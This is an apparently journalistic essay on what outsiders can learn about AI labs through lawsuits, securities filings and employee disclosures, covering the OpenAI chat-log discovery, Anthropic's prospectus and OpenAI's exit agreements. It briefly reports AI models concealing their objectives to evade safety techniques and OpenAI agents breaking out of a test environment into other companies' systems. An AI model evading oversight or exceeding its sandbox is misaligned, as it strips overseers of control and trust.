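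More seriously, the publishers allege that the whole exercise was unnecessary. They say OpenAI had already searched its training data and chat logs for their articles, including in an internal project called Giraffe, while telling the court for two years that it could not. They rely on the second deposition of an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported in March 2026 that Wang had found him unprepared for the first. She has not endorsed the wider accusation, and OpenAI calls it false, according to the Free Speech Center. The public copy of the deposition is largely blacked out, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026), so readers cannot easily judge the accusation for themselves.

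A sandbox protects a lab's secrets well, but the visitors and the judge have to rely on the lab to say what its own tools can do. Questioning an engineer under oath at the start would probably have saved a lot of time.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeats their articles to its users. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep all chat logs it would otherwise delete, including those users had asked it to delete (Wang, 2025). The publishers then requested a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. But OpenAI then changed its mind and proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

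Wang refused that proposal in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. One reason was that conversations without any copied news can still matter to fair use, since they show what people use ChatGPT for. The National Law Review lists three safeguards Wang relied on: the sample was a tiny fraction of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order covered what remained. OpenAI says it also set up access controls to stop the plaintiffs from copying or printing irrelevant conversations.

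OpenAI used an AI tool to remove identifying details from the logs, and the version it delivered in December 2025 had more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand for each conversation. Wang called that version unusable. OpenAI delivered one with fewer redactions on 22 January. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it had a filter to block the copying of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

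The sample gave outsiders a figure they did not have before. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that its expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions of the publishers' articles, a rate of 0.00012%. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' own experts found even lower rates. Those experts also sent more than 250 million prompts to OpenAI's models, including some that are not public, to extract copied text, and got fragments of less than 2.6% of the works. The publishers answer that the sample is skewed. OpenAI had replaced more than 1.7 million of the conversations they chose, mostly because it had kept deleting logs after Wang told it to stop. The publishers put more weight on the articles OpenAI took in the first place, which they count at 10.8 million, according to PPC Land.

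OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale could not be proportionate to the case, and the users concerned had no part in the dispute. Removing names does little to protect someone who has described an illness, a marriage and an employer in a single conversation. But OpenAI's alternative would have let the defendant decide which evidence existed, and the dispute over Giraffe shows why the publishers would not trust its searches. Giving a limited sample to a few lawyers and experts seems justified because it allows an independent count. The order to keep deleted chats is harder to defend. Although the data stayed with OpenAI, the order affected everyone who had deleted a conversation, including those whose conversations never entered the sample.

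### Suits over harm to users

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. Their complaint quotes conversations with ChatGPT that they found on his phone, and alleges that OpenAI rushed safety testing of its model GPT-4o to get ahead of Google. The conversations are documentary evidence, but the family's lawyers chose which parts to quote. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and filed fuller transcripts under seal. The claim about testing remains an allegation, which the company's internal records could support or refute. Only a judge or jury could make a finding on either point.

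*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, when the company already faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. Florida had sued in June. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users.

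These complaints are too recent to have revealed much, but states have some advantages over families that sue. Consumer-protection laws generally let an attorney general demand a company's records before suing. A state can also more easily refuse a confidential settlement than a grieving parent can. When Minnesota settled with the tobacco companies in 1998, it required them to keep millions of internal documents open to the public. A state could ask an AI lab for the same.

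### How an outsider opens a court file

A person with no stake in a lawsuit can ask the judge to unseal documents in the court file, and sometimes nobody objects. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia after ChatGPT generated a false accusation of embezzlement against him. In November 2024 the court sealed parts of the record, and a technology law clinic at New York University later asked the court to open them. At a hearing in April 2025, neither Walters nor OpenAI opposed the request. Judge Tracie Cason's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) opened the papers, which had been sealed for five months, because nobody had shown that harm to anyone's privacy clearly outweighed the public interest.

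X Corp., the social media company that xAI later bought, fought a request to unseal a list of its owners. Court rules had required the company to file the list in a case brought by former Twitter employees, and the judge let it do so under seal. Jacob Silverman, a journalist, asked to see the list in July 2024, a year after the case had left that court. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Intervene and Unseal Corporate Disclosure Statement* (2024) says that a court keeps control of its own files after a case ends, that someone who only wants to unseal a record does not need a legal claim of his own, and that a delay of about a year is not too long. The company then has to justify the secrecy with facts.

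X Corp. could not do that. It said that it had always kept its owners confidential, that investors expected this, and that rivals might somehow benefit from the names. Judge Susan Illston called this little more than conjecture and ordered X Corp. to publish the whole list. She added that the public has its own interest in knowing who owns a company in court, because a judge might have a stake in it. Silverman filed a similar motion in a second case against X Corp. In *Notice of Motion and Motion of Non-Party Jacob Silverman to Intervene*, Townsend (2024) argued for a First Amendment right of access as well. Townsend worked for the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, and few freelance journalists could pursue such a motion without that kind of help.

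Such a motion could not make the 20 million chat logs public, because they went to the publishers' lawyers and experts and not into the court's file. The blacked-out passages in the September 2026 briefs are in the file, so a reporter could ask the court to unseal them. OpenAI would have better arguments for hiding a training method than X Corp. had for hiding its shareholders, but calling information sensitive is not enough. In July 2025 Wang refused to seal filings that OpenAI said contained proprietary information about its technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shield ‘Sensitive’ Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025).

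## Anthropic's prospectus: what securities law made it say

Musk and the publishers had to sue OpenAI to get a judge to order disclosure, but a lab that wants to sell shares to the public must disclose a great deal even without a lawsuit. In the United States, it files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the share markets. The main part of the form is the prospectus, which covers the company's business, accounts, owners and risks. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

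### What a company discloses before it lists

Labs raise their early money in private sales, which the public learns very little about. A company that uses the most common exemption from registration sends the SEC a short notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. The notice names the directors and senior executives and gives the amount sold and the number of investors, but it contains no accounts and nothing about the product. According to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the time it published its prospectus.

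Large investors in a start-up usually learn more, because they sign an investors' rights agreement that entitles them to receive regular accounts, and often a budget, in confidence. Shareholders of a Delaware company can also ask to inspect some of its records if they have a proper purpose, though start-ups commonly ask employees who own shares to waive that right. The SEC has some power over private companies too, and in 2024 whistleblowers complained to it about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements.

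Confidential figures sometimes leak. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had told investors its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. The official figure, published a few weeks later, was $16.96 billion. A leaked profit figure was further off. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites Bloomberg for an adjusted operating margin of 11%, but Anthropic reported 15%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Companies choose what to leave out of an "adjusted" margin, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

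### OpenAI's losses in Microsoft's accounts

A private lab's finances can also show up in the accounts of a listed company that has invested in it. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and accounts for it by the equity method, so it adds its share of OpenAI's profit or loss to its own result every quarter. If a shareholder that owns 25% of a company records a loss of $1 billion this way, the company lost about $4 billion.

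Microsoft's accounts for the quarter to September 2025 contained a charge of $4.1 billion. Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter* recounts that an analyst asked whether the whole charge came from OpenAI's losses, and Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said it did. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* gives a slightly lower estimate. Dividing the after-tax charge, $3.1 billion, by 27%, Microsoft's stake after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, gives the same figure. But Microsoft owned more than 27% during the quarter, and the charge before tax was larger, so this calculation contains two errors that partly cancel out. OpenAI probably lost more than $10 billion in three months, but nobody could work out the exact sum from Microsoft's accounts.

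The same line has since become much less informative. In the next quarter Microsoft reported a gain of $7.6 billion on OpenAI. om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) explains that most of this was an accounting gain, recorded because the reorganisation left Microsoft with a smaller share of a more valuable company. Microsoft recorded a loss of $14 million in the quarter to March 2026, and its *FY27 Q1* results show a gain of $207 million for the quarter to September 2026. A figure close to zero could mean that OpenAI nearly broke even, or equally that it kept losing billions while new investors paid higher prices for its shares, giving Microsoft a gain that roughly offset its share of those losses.

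A disclosure by Microsoft is now more useful. The company took in $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That gives outsiders an idea of what OpenAI pays its most important supplier, but Microsoft published the figure for its own shareholders and could stop if OpenAI became a smaller customer.

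### From confidential draft to public offering

A company may send the SEC a draft registration statement for private review. Anthropic did so on 1 June 2026 and announced it in a short notice that gave neither a price nor the number of shares (Anthropic, 2026). For almost five months, the SEC's staff could read the draft and question the company about it, but the public could not see it.

The company must publish its filing at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic's first public version left out the third quarter and, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, gave the total of its computing commitments as "more than $" followed by an empty space. An amendment of 2 November filled both gaps. On 10 November Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion,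 according to ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026). It sold the shares at $83. Ordinary buyers had 24 days between the first public version and the first day of trading to read some 300 pages and 33 exhibits.

Form S-1 lists what a company has to cover, including audited accounts, executives' pay, major shareholders, lawsuits and important contracts. The company must also add any material information needed to keep the rest from being misleading. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For a possible future event, American courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would matter, so an unlikely danger can be material if it is serious enough.

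The risk factors section has to explain what makes the shares a risky investment. Anthropic's runs to about 94 pages, and a summary lists 18 main risks.

### Money and computing power

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Most of the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half was an accounting charge, recorded because Anthropic had issued notes that convert into its shares and their value rose along with the company's.

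The number missing in October was $895.4 billion, the total of the purchase commitments and leases Anthropic has signed, nearly all for computing power and the buildings and equipment that go with it. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due within a year and nearly half the total before the end of 2030, and that about $213.8 billion depends on conditions or on contracts that can still end early. Even so, Anthropic has to pay about $100 billion a year until 2030, while its revenue at the third-quarter rate is about $68 billion a year.

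Anthropic has enough cash that it is not yet under pressure to release models early. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what falls due in the following year. Its longer-term position depends on fast growth. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage-based sales brought in 80% of first-half revenue and that many customers have made no long-term commitment, while Anthropic must pay for some computing power whether it uses it or not. An executive who wanted to hold back a profitable model for six months would have to take those bills into account.

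Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that customers who broke its usage policy or terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion of $33.2 billion. Fully enforcing those rules would therefore cost Anthropic a lot of money. The estimate combines violations of every kind, so readers can learn little from it about how often anyone used Claude for something dangerous.

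Anthropic published the contracts behind the figures as exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes paying 9% interest instead of in cash. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out those targets, along with chip prices and several of the prices at which debt converts into shares.

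SEC rules let a company black out part of a contract if the information is not material and the company treats it as private or confidential. The company decides this itself, without prior permission, though SEC staff can ask for the full text. An investor might well want to know what Anthropic has to earn to unlock $30 billion, so the target may be material.

### Who controls Anthropic

The prospectus is most useful for learning who could stop Anthropic's executives. On its cover, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits alongside its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's founders thought this was not enough, because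 the legal form allows directors to consider the public interest but does not make them answerable to anyone except shareholders. The founders therefore split power between several classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose |
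| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |

The founders' power does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but together they would keep 50.1% of the vote even if they gave away nearly all of it, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If most of them cannot agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. They lose this voting power after 90 days in which fewer than three founders belong to their company. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that, until then, they "generally will not be able to affect the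 outcome of any matter".

The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they choose a majority of the board, which under Delaware law can dismiss the chief executive. On paper, then, the trust could have Dario Amodei removed. But its share carries no vote on general shareholder matters, where the founders have a majority. Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the filing closely, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees who leave for a competitor lose their Class E shares, so they can no longer help overrule it.

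Anthropic says the trust's seats are for people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Four of the five are filled. The trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on security. None of them made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks they make a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, although trustees can hire experts and may need independence more than technical knowledge.

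The public learned how OpenAI's board had worked in 2023 from testimony given two years later. Anthropic's rules are available before any comparable crisis, which is an improvement. But outsiders cannot tell from the rules whether the trustees would use their power against a founder, or whether they have privately objected to anything.

### Investigations and political disputes

Most of Anthropic's dispute with the federal government was public before the prospectus. The company had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War declared the company a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a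 district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The prospectus adds that the company expects customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts even if Anthropic wins in court. Nolan also lists nationalisation among the political risks.

One of the prospectus's smaller disclosures was that in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, sent Anthropic a demand for information about privacy, data protection and the safety and security of its products. This was probably news to most readers, because the commission normally keeps its investigations confidential. The demand does not prove any wrongdoing.

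### What Anthropic told investors about its models

Anthropic warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that people inside the company share this worry. Amodei, its chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If he believes that, a prospectus that omitted the danger would be hard to defend.

The passages about Anthropic's own work are more specific. Anthropic says its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It warns that a misaligned model in internal use could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into later models. Charnock and colleagues asked labs for more disclosure because of much the same fear. Anthropic also reports that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by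 concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

The statement that models have become better at concealment describes something Anthropic has observed and would be false otherwise, unlike a sentence about what AI "could" do, which would be true of any lab in any year. But it doesn't specify how much better, in which model or on which test. Anthropic's system cards, which the company publishes by choice, have far more of that detail.

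In its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic added a further warning that, based on its internal estimates and its expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its own safety rules. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and reaching it triggers extra precautions. This may be the most important sentence about safety in the filing, and it was not in the version from a week earlier. The estimates may have changed, or someone may have decided that the October text said too little. The SEC's correspondence with Anthropic may explain the change, but the SEC usually publishes such letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect. Anthropic did not give investors the evidence for its conclusion, and when a committee of MPs asked a month later for the unredacted METR report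 on the same subject, it refused.

Mowshowitz criticizes the warnings for mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treating misalignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, and playing down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. He also points out that using AI to build better AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The prospectus therefore presents the same activity as both a danger and the reason to buy the shares. That seems to describe Anthropic's position honestly, and investors can at least see the conflict.

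### How far liability makes a prospectus reliable

The SEC does not check whether any of this is true. Its staff ask questions and can hold up an offering, but the cover of every prospectus carries a notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. The threat of lawsuits makes a prospectus credible.

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the newly registered shares can sue if the registration statement contained a false statement of material fact, or left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has few defences. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares, of which Anthropic had 22, can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, so they have reason to question the company's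 claims before publication. A person who deliberately lies in a registration statement can also go to prison.

A blog post about safety gets much less scrutiny. A false one might break consumer-protection law, and investors can sue over lies told outside a prospectus, but they generally have to prove intent or recklessness. Because Anthropic's claim about its models' concealment appears in a prospectus, somebody very probably asked to see the evidence. If it appeared only in a blog post, a reader could reasonably wonder whether a lawyer had ever done so.

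Liability does much less to make warnings informative. Investors sue companies for omitting a danger but hardly ever for listing too many, so lawyers list every danger they can think of, mixing the serious ones with dozens of routine ones. Courts have set one useful limit. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing misuse of its users' data as something that might happen when it already had. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it without deciding the case. A lab takes a similar risk if it warns that its models "may" evade controls when it has already recorded cases in which they did.

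The law also measures harm by what investors lose. If a false statement about safety harmed a hospital or a city but did not affect the share price, shareholders would have no damages to claim, and the victims could not sue under section 11. The prospectus discusses insurance from the same point of view. Anthropic warns that after a catastrophe "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover the damage. It also discloses that some agreements with outside evaluators expose it to unlimited liability for certain third-party claims. Both disclosures are useful, but they concern who would pay for a disaster rather than how Anthropic would prevent one.

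### After the listing, and the other labs

Anthropic now owes the SEC an annual report with audited accounts, shorter reports during the year (by long practice quarterly), and notices of certain important events, usually within four business days. These duties produce disclosure regularly, whereas a lawsuit produces it once. But US law does not require a listed company to announce every material fact as soon as it learns of it. Events that require prompt notice include a change of chief executive, a bankruptcy and, since 2023, a material cyberattack. The list does not include discovering that a model deceives its developers, so Anthropic could wait until its next periodic report to disclose this, unless it was selling shares in the meantime or had said something that the discovery made misleading.

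Musk's xAI reached the stock market as part of SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026. SpaceX went public in June and initially raised $75 billion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. SpaceX's prospectus carries the same liability as Anthropic's, but SpaceX also has rocket and satellite internet businesses, so a safety failure that would be material to a company that sells only AI might not be material to SpaceX. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division are parts of even larger businesses, which helps explain why decades of filings by listed technology companies have revealed so little about particular models.

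OpenAI has confidentially filed for a public offering and has indicated that it will probably list in 2027, the Milwaukee Sun reports, citing CNBC. The SEC's staff may therefore already have OpenAI's accounts, which outsiders are still trying to estimate from Microsoft's.

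## Employees who speak: exit agreements, open letters and leaks

Lawyers review every sentence of a prospectus before the public sees it. An employee can tell outsiders what the lawyers left out, without waiting for a lawsuit or a share sale. But labs have ways of keeping staff quiet, and for several years OpenAI had an unusually strong one.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Start-up employees usually take part of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that they earn gradually. An employer can't normally take back "vested" equity, which the employee has already earned. In May 2024 Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to a passage from Piper's article quoted in Futurism. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement,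 could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

Several senior people had just left OpenAI, and outsiders were guessing at the reasons because former employees would not talk. In an extract in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Piper attributes their silence to the company's exit agreement.

Sam Altman replied that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", Business Insider reported. He apologised for the contracts, and Gizmodo quotes him as writing that he "did not know this was happening" and "should have". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. His message also leaked to Vox, and a blogger, Hasnain, reproduces part of it.

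On 22 May Vox published a selection from hundreds of leaked pages. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handled the staff's equity, which gave it wide powers to take equity back. Kwon signed a separation letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain" vested equity, which OpenAI called units. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the separation papers expired after seven days.

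Altman's signature does not prove that he knew about the threat, since executives sign long documents without reading them closely. Kwon's signature is harder to excuse, because the separation letter states the condition in one plain sentence.

Readers could compare the wording, dates and signatures in the leaked papers with what Altman had said a few days earlier, without having to trust the leaker. That makes a leaked document stronger evidence than most of what employees say. But the leaker chose what to send and Vox chose what to print, so outsiders could not tell how many people had faced the threat. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but the threat could still have kept former employees quiet.

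Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and it released them from the ban on criticism unless the ban bound both sides. After Vox's report, outsiders could infer very little from a former employee's silence or friendly farewell post, either of which had seemed to suggest that nothing was badly wrong at OpenAI.

### The right to warn

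On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that labs know a great deal about their models' abilities and faults but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public, which leaves employees among the few people who can hold a lab to account. They wrote that whistleblower law was not much help because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were still legal.

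They asked labs to accept four principles:

1. A lab would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would let them raise concerns in public as well, as long as they protected trade secrets.
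4. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth principle goes furthest, though the signatories accepted that staff should try the anonymous process first once an adequate one existed. Saunders, one of the signatories, drew a distinction that helps explain it in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He separates trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. An email in which a manager overrules a safety team would be confidential but hardly a trade secret. Much of what outsiders want to know about safety is probably of this kind.

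The letter contained almost no new facts. Its signatories accused no lab by name and described no incident, but readers could learn more from the list of signatures. Five people who had left OpenAI gave their names, while all four who still worked there signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person who signed by name while working for a lab. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the five, had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement although he expected to lose his equity.

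### A complaint to the securities regulator

Others complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts. SEC rules forbid companies, public or private, to stop anyone from reporting possible breaches of securities law to the agency, which also pays informants a share of large penalties. According to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024), at least one whistleblower alleged that OpenAI made employees get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and made them give up any reward.

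The SEC received the complaint in June 2024, but the public learned of it only through Senator Chuck Grassley's office. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* explains that the office gave reporters copies of a 1 July letter from the whistleblowers' lawyers urging the SEC's chair to act. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from a law firm that represents whistleblowers, states as fact that the contracts were illegal, although this was an allegation. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* reports that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not find out whether an investigation had begun. In August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might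 be stifling legally protected reports.

A regulator, unlike a newspaper, can demand every version of a contract and question the people who drafted it. Outsiders learn much less from a report made to a regulator. In this case they got a lawyer's description of the terms, whereas Vox's readers had seen OpenAI's own documents. Outsiders might have learned nothing if Grassley's office had kept the letter private.

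### A letter that the bosses signed

By 2026 employees of the big labs were writing letters on a far larger scale. One such letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into other companies' systems. The letter, which Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces, warns that AI may soon develop faster than people can understand or control it, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

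*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved that day, contains 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the total passed 1,200 the next day.

The letter was hardly a revolt, since its signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In June Anthropic had become the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees took a clearer stand against their own management in another letter that year, when nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure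 to loosen limits on the use of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* notes that both companies were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement that Anthropic had turned down.

Because *Pacing the Frontier* had so much approval from company leaders, signing it carried little risk and revealed little about any particular lab. The signatures did show that leaders of fiercely competing companies shared the worry. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said one reason to sign was that the statement would help everyone know that others saw a possible need to coordinate. Despite the leaders' approval, 267 people, almost a quarter of the total, signed anonymously. Some may have feared their employers, and others may not have wanted strangers to find their names.

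Seventy signatories added public comments, some of which are more informative than the statement. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that a year earlier he wrote his own code, but now he gives Claude general instructions and lets it run the experiments. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, said that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous, but said he had seen how it "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". He did not say which corners, or whether Anthropic had cut any. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called for more openness about how labs train their most advanced models and use them internally, because voters and officials cannot make decisions about things they don't know about.

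### Jacob Coxon's resignation

One of the people on the list, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic in September. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a long post on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that staff at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, and that those at Anthropic had but were racing anyway because they thought no rival would be as careful. According to ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

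Coxon described attitudes, not a specific event that a reader could look into. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, had been more specific when he resigned in May 2024, saying that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had publicly promised it a fifth of what the company then had. A reporter could ask OpenAI for the figures, but couldn't check in a comparable way whether hundreds of people have taken something seriously enough.

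The replies from two colleagues who had not resigned were more useful. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed that people there believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. This added little, because Amodei had given similar odds, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that AI researchers gave comparable answers in a 2022 survey. But Hubinger, who is in a very good position to know, also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and is not clearly on track to get one.

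Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that nobody can yet reliably align such models, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He added that employees worry more the more senior they are. Outsiders cannot check this claim, though the names at the top of the July letter are consistent with it.

### How far to believe an insider

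People who speak out are not a random sample of a lab's staff. Someone who thinks the safety work is going well has little reason to resign over it, and a satisfied employee's post would not reach 100 million people. Coxon's account of the mood at OpenAI and Anthropic may be accurate, but readers can't tell from it how common his view is. The July list of signatories helps a little because it is so long, but it leaves out everyone who read the statement and decided not to sign.

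Someone who works inside a lab may also not have seen the events they describe. Ilya Sutskever sat on OpenAI's board, yet his testimony showed that important parts of his memo against Altman came from other people. Nobody has questioned Coxon or Hubinger under oath. Readers can at least ask whether a speaker is describing something they did or saw, or only a general impression.

A leaker's motive matters less when there are documents. OpenAI's separation letter would read the same if the leaker had wanted revenge. Motive matters a great deal for an unsupported claim, but it is hard to judge from outside. A researcher who resigns may want attention or a job elsewhere, but if he keeps his shares, his criticism may also lower their value. Hubinger and Marks wrote while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and they had to go on working there, so it is hard to see what they stood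 to gain.

Employees who speak out can lose their jobs and struggle to find new ones. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who helped lead its ethical AI team, after she protested at a colleague's dismissal. She later recalled being terrified that she would never work in technology again, according to San Francisco Public Press. The same article describes former Meta employees who were unemployed for years after exposing the company's conduct. However, the people who signed the 2024 letter by name have continued their careers. The risk makes those who speak more believable, since few people would take it for a trivial complaint. It also means that outsiders hear mostly from people with savings, famous names or another job to go to, and seldom from contractors on short contracts.

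### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, added protection for whistleblowers at developers of frontier models. The protection applies fully only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk even if the lab has broken no law. Such a danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

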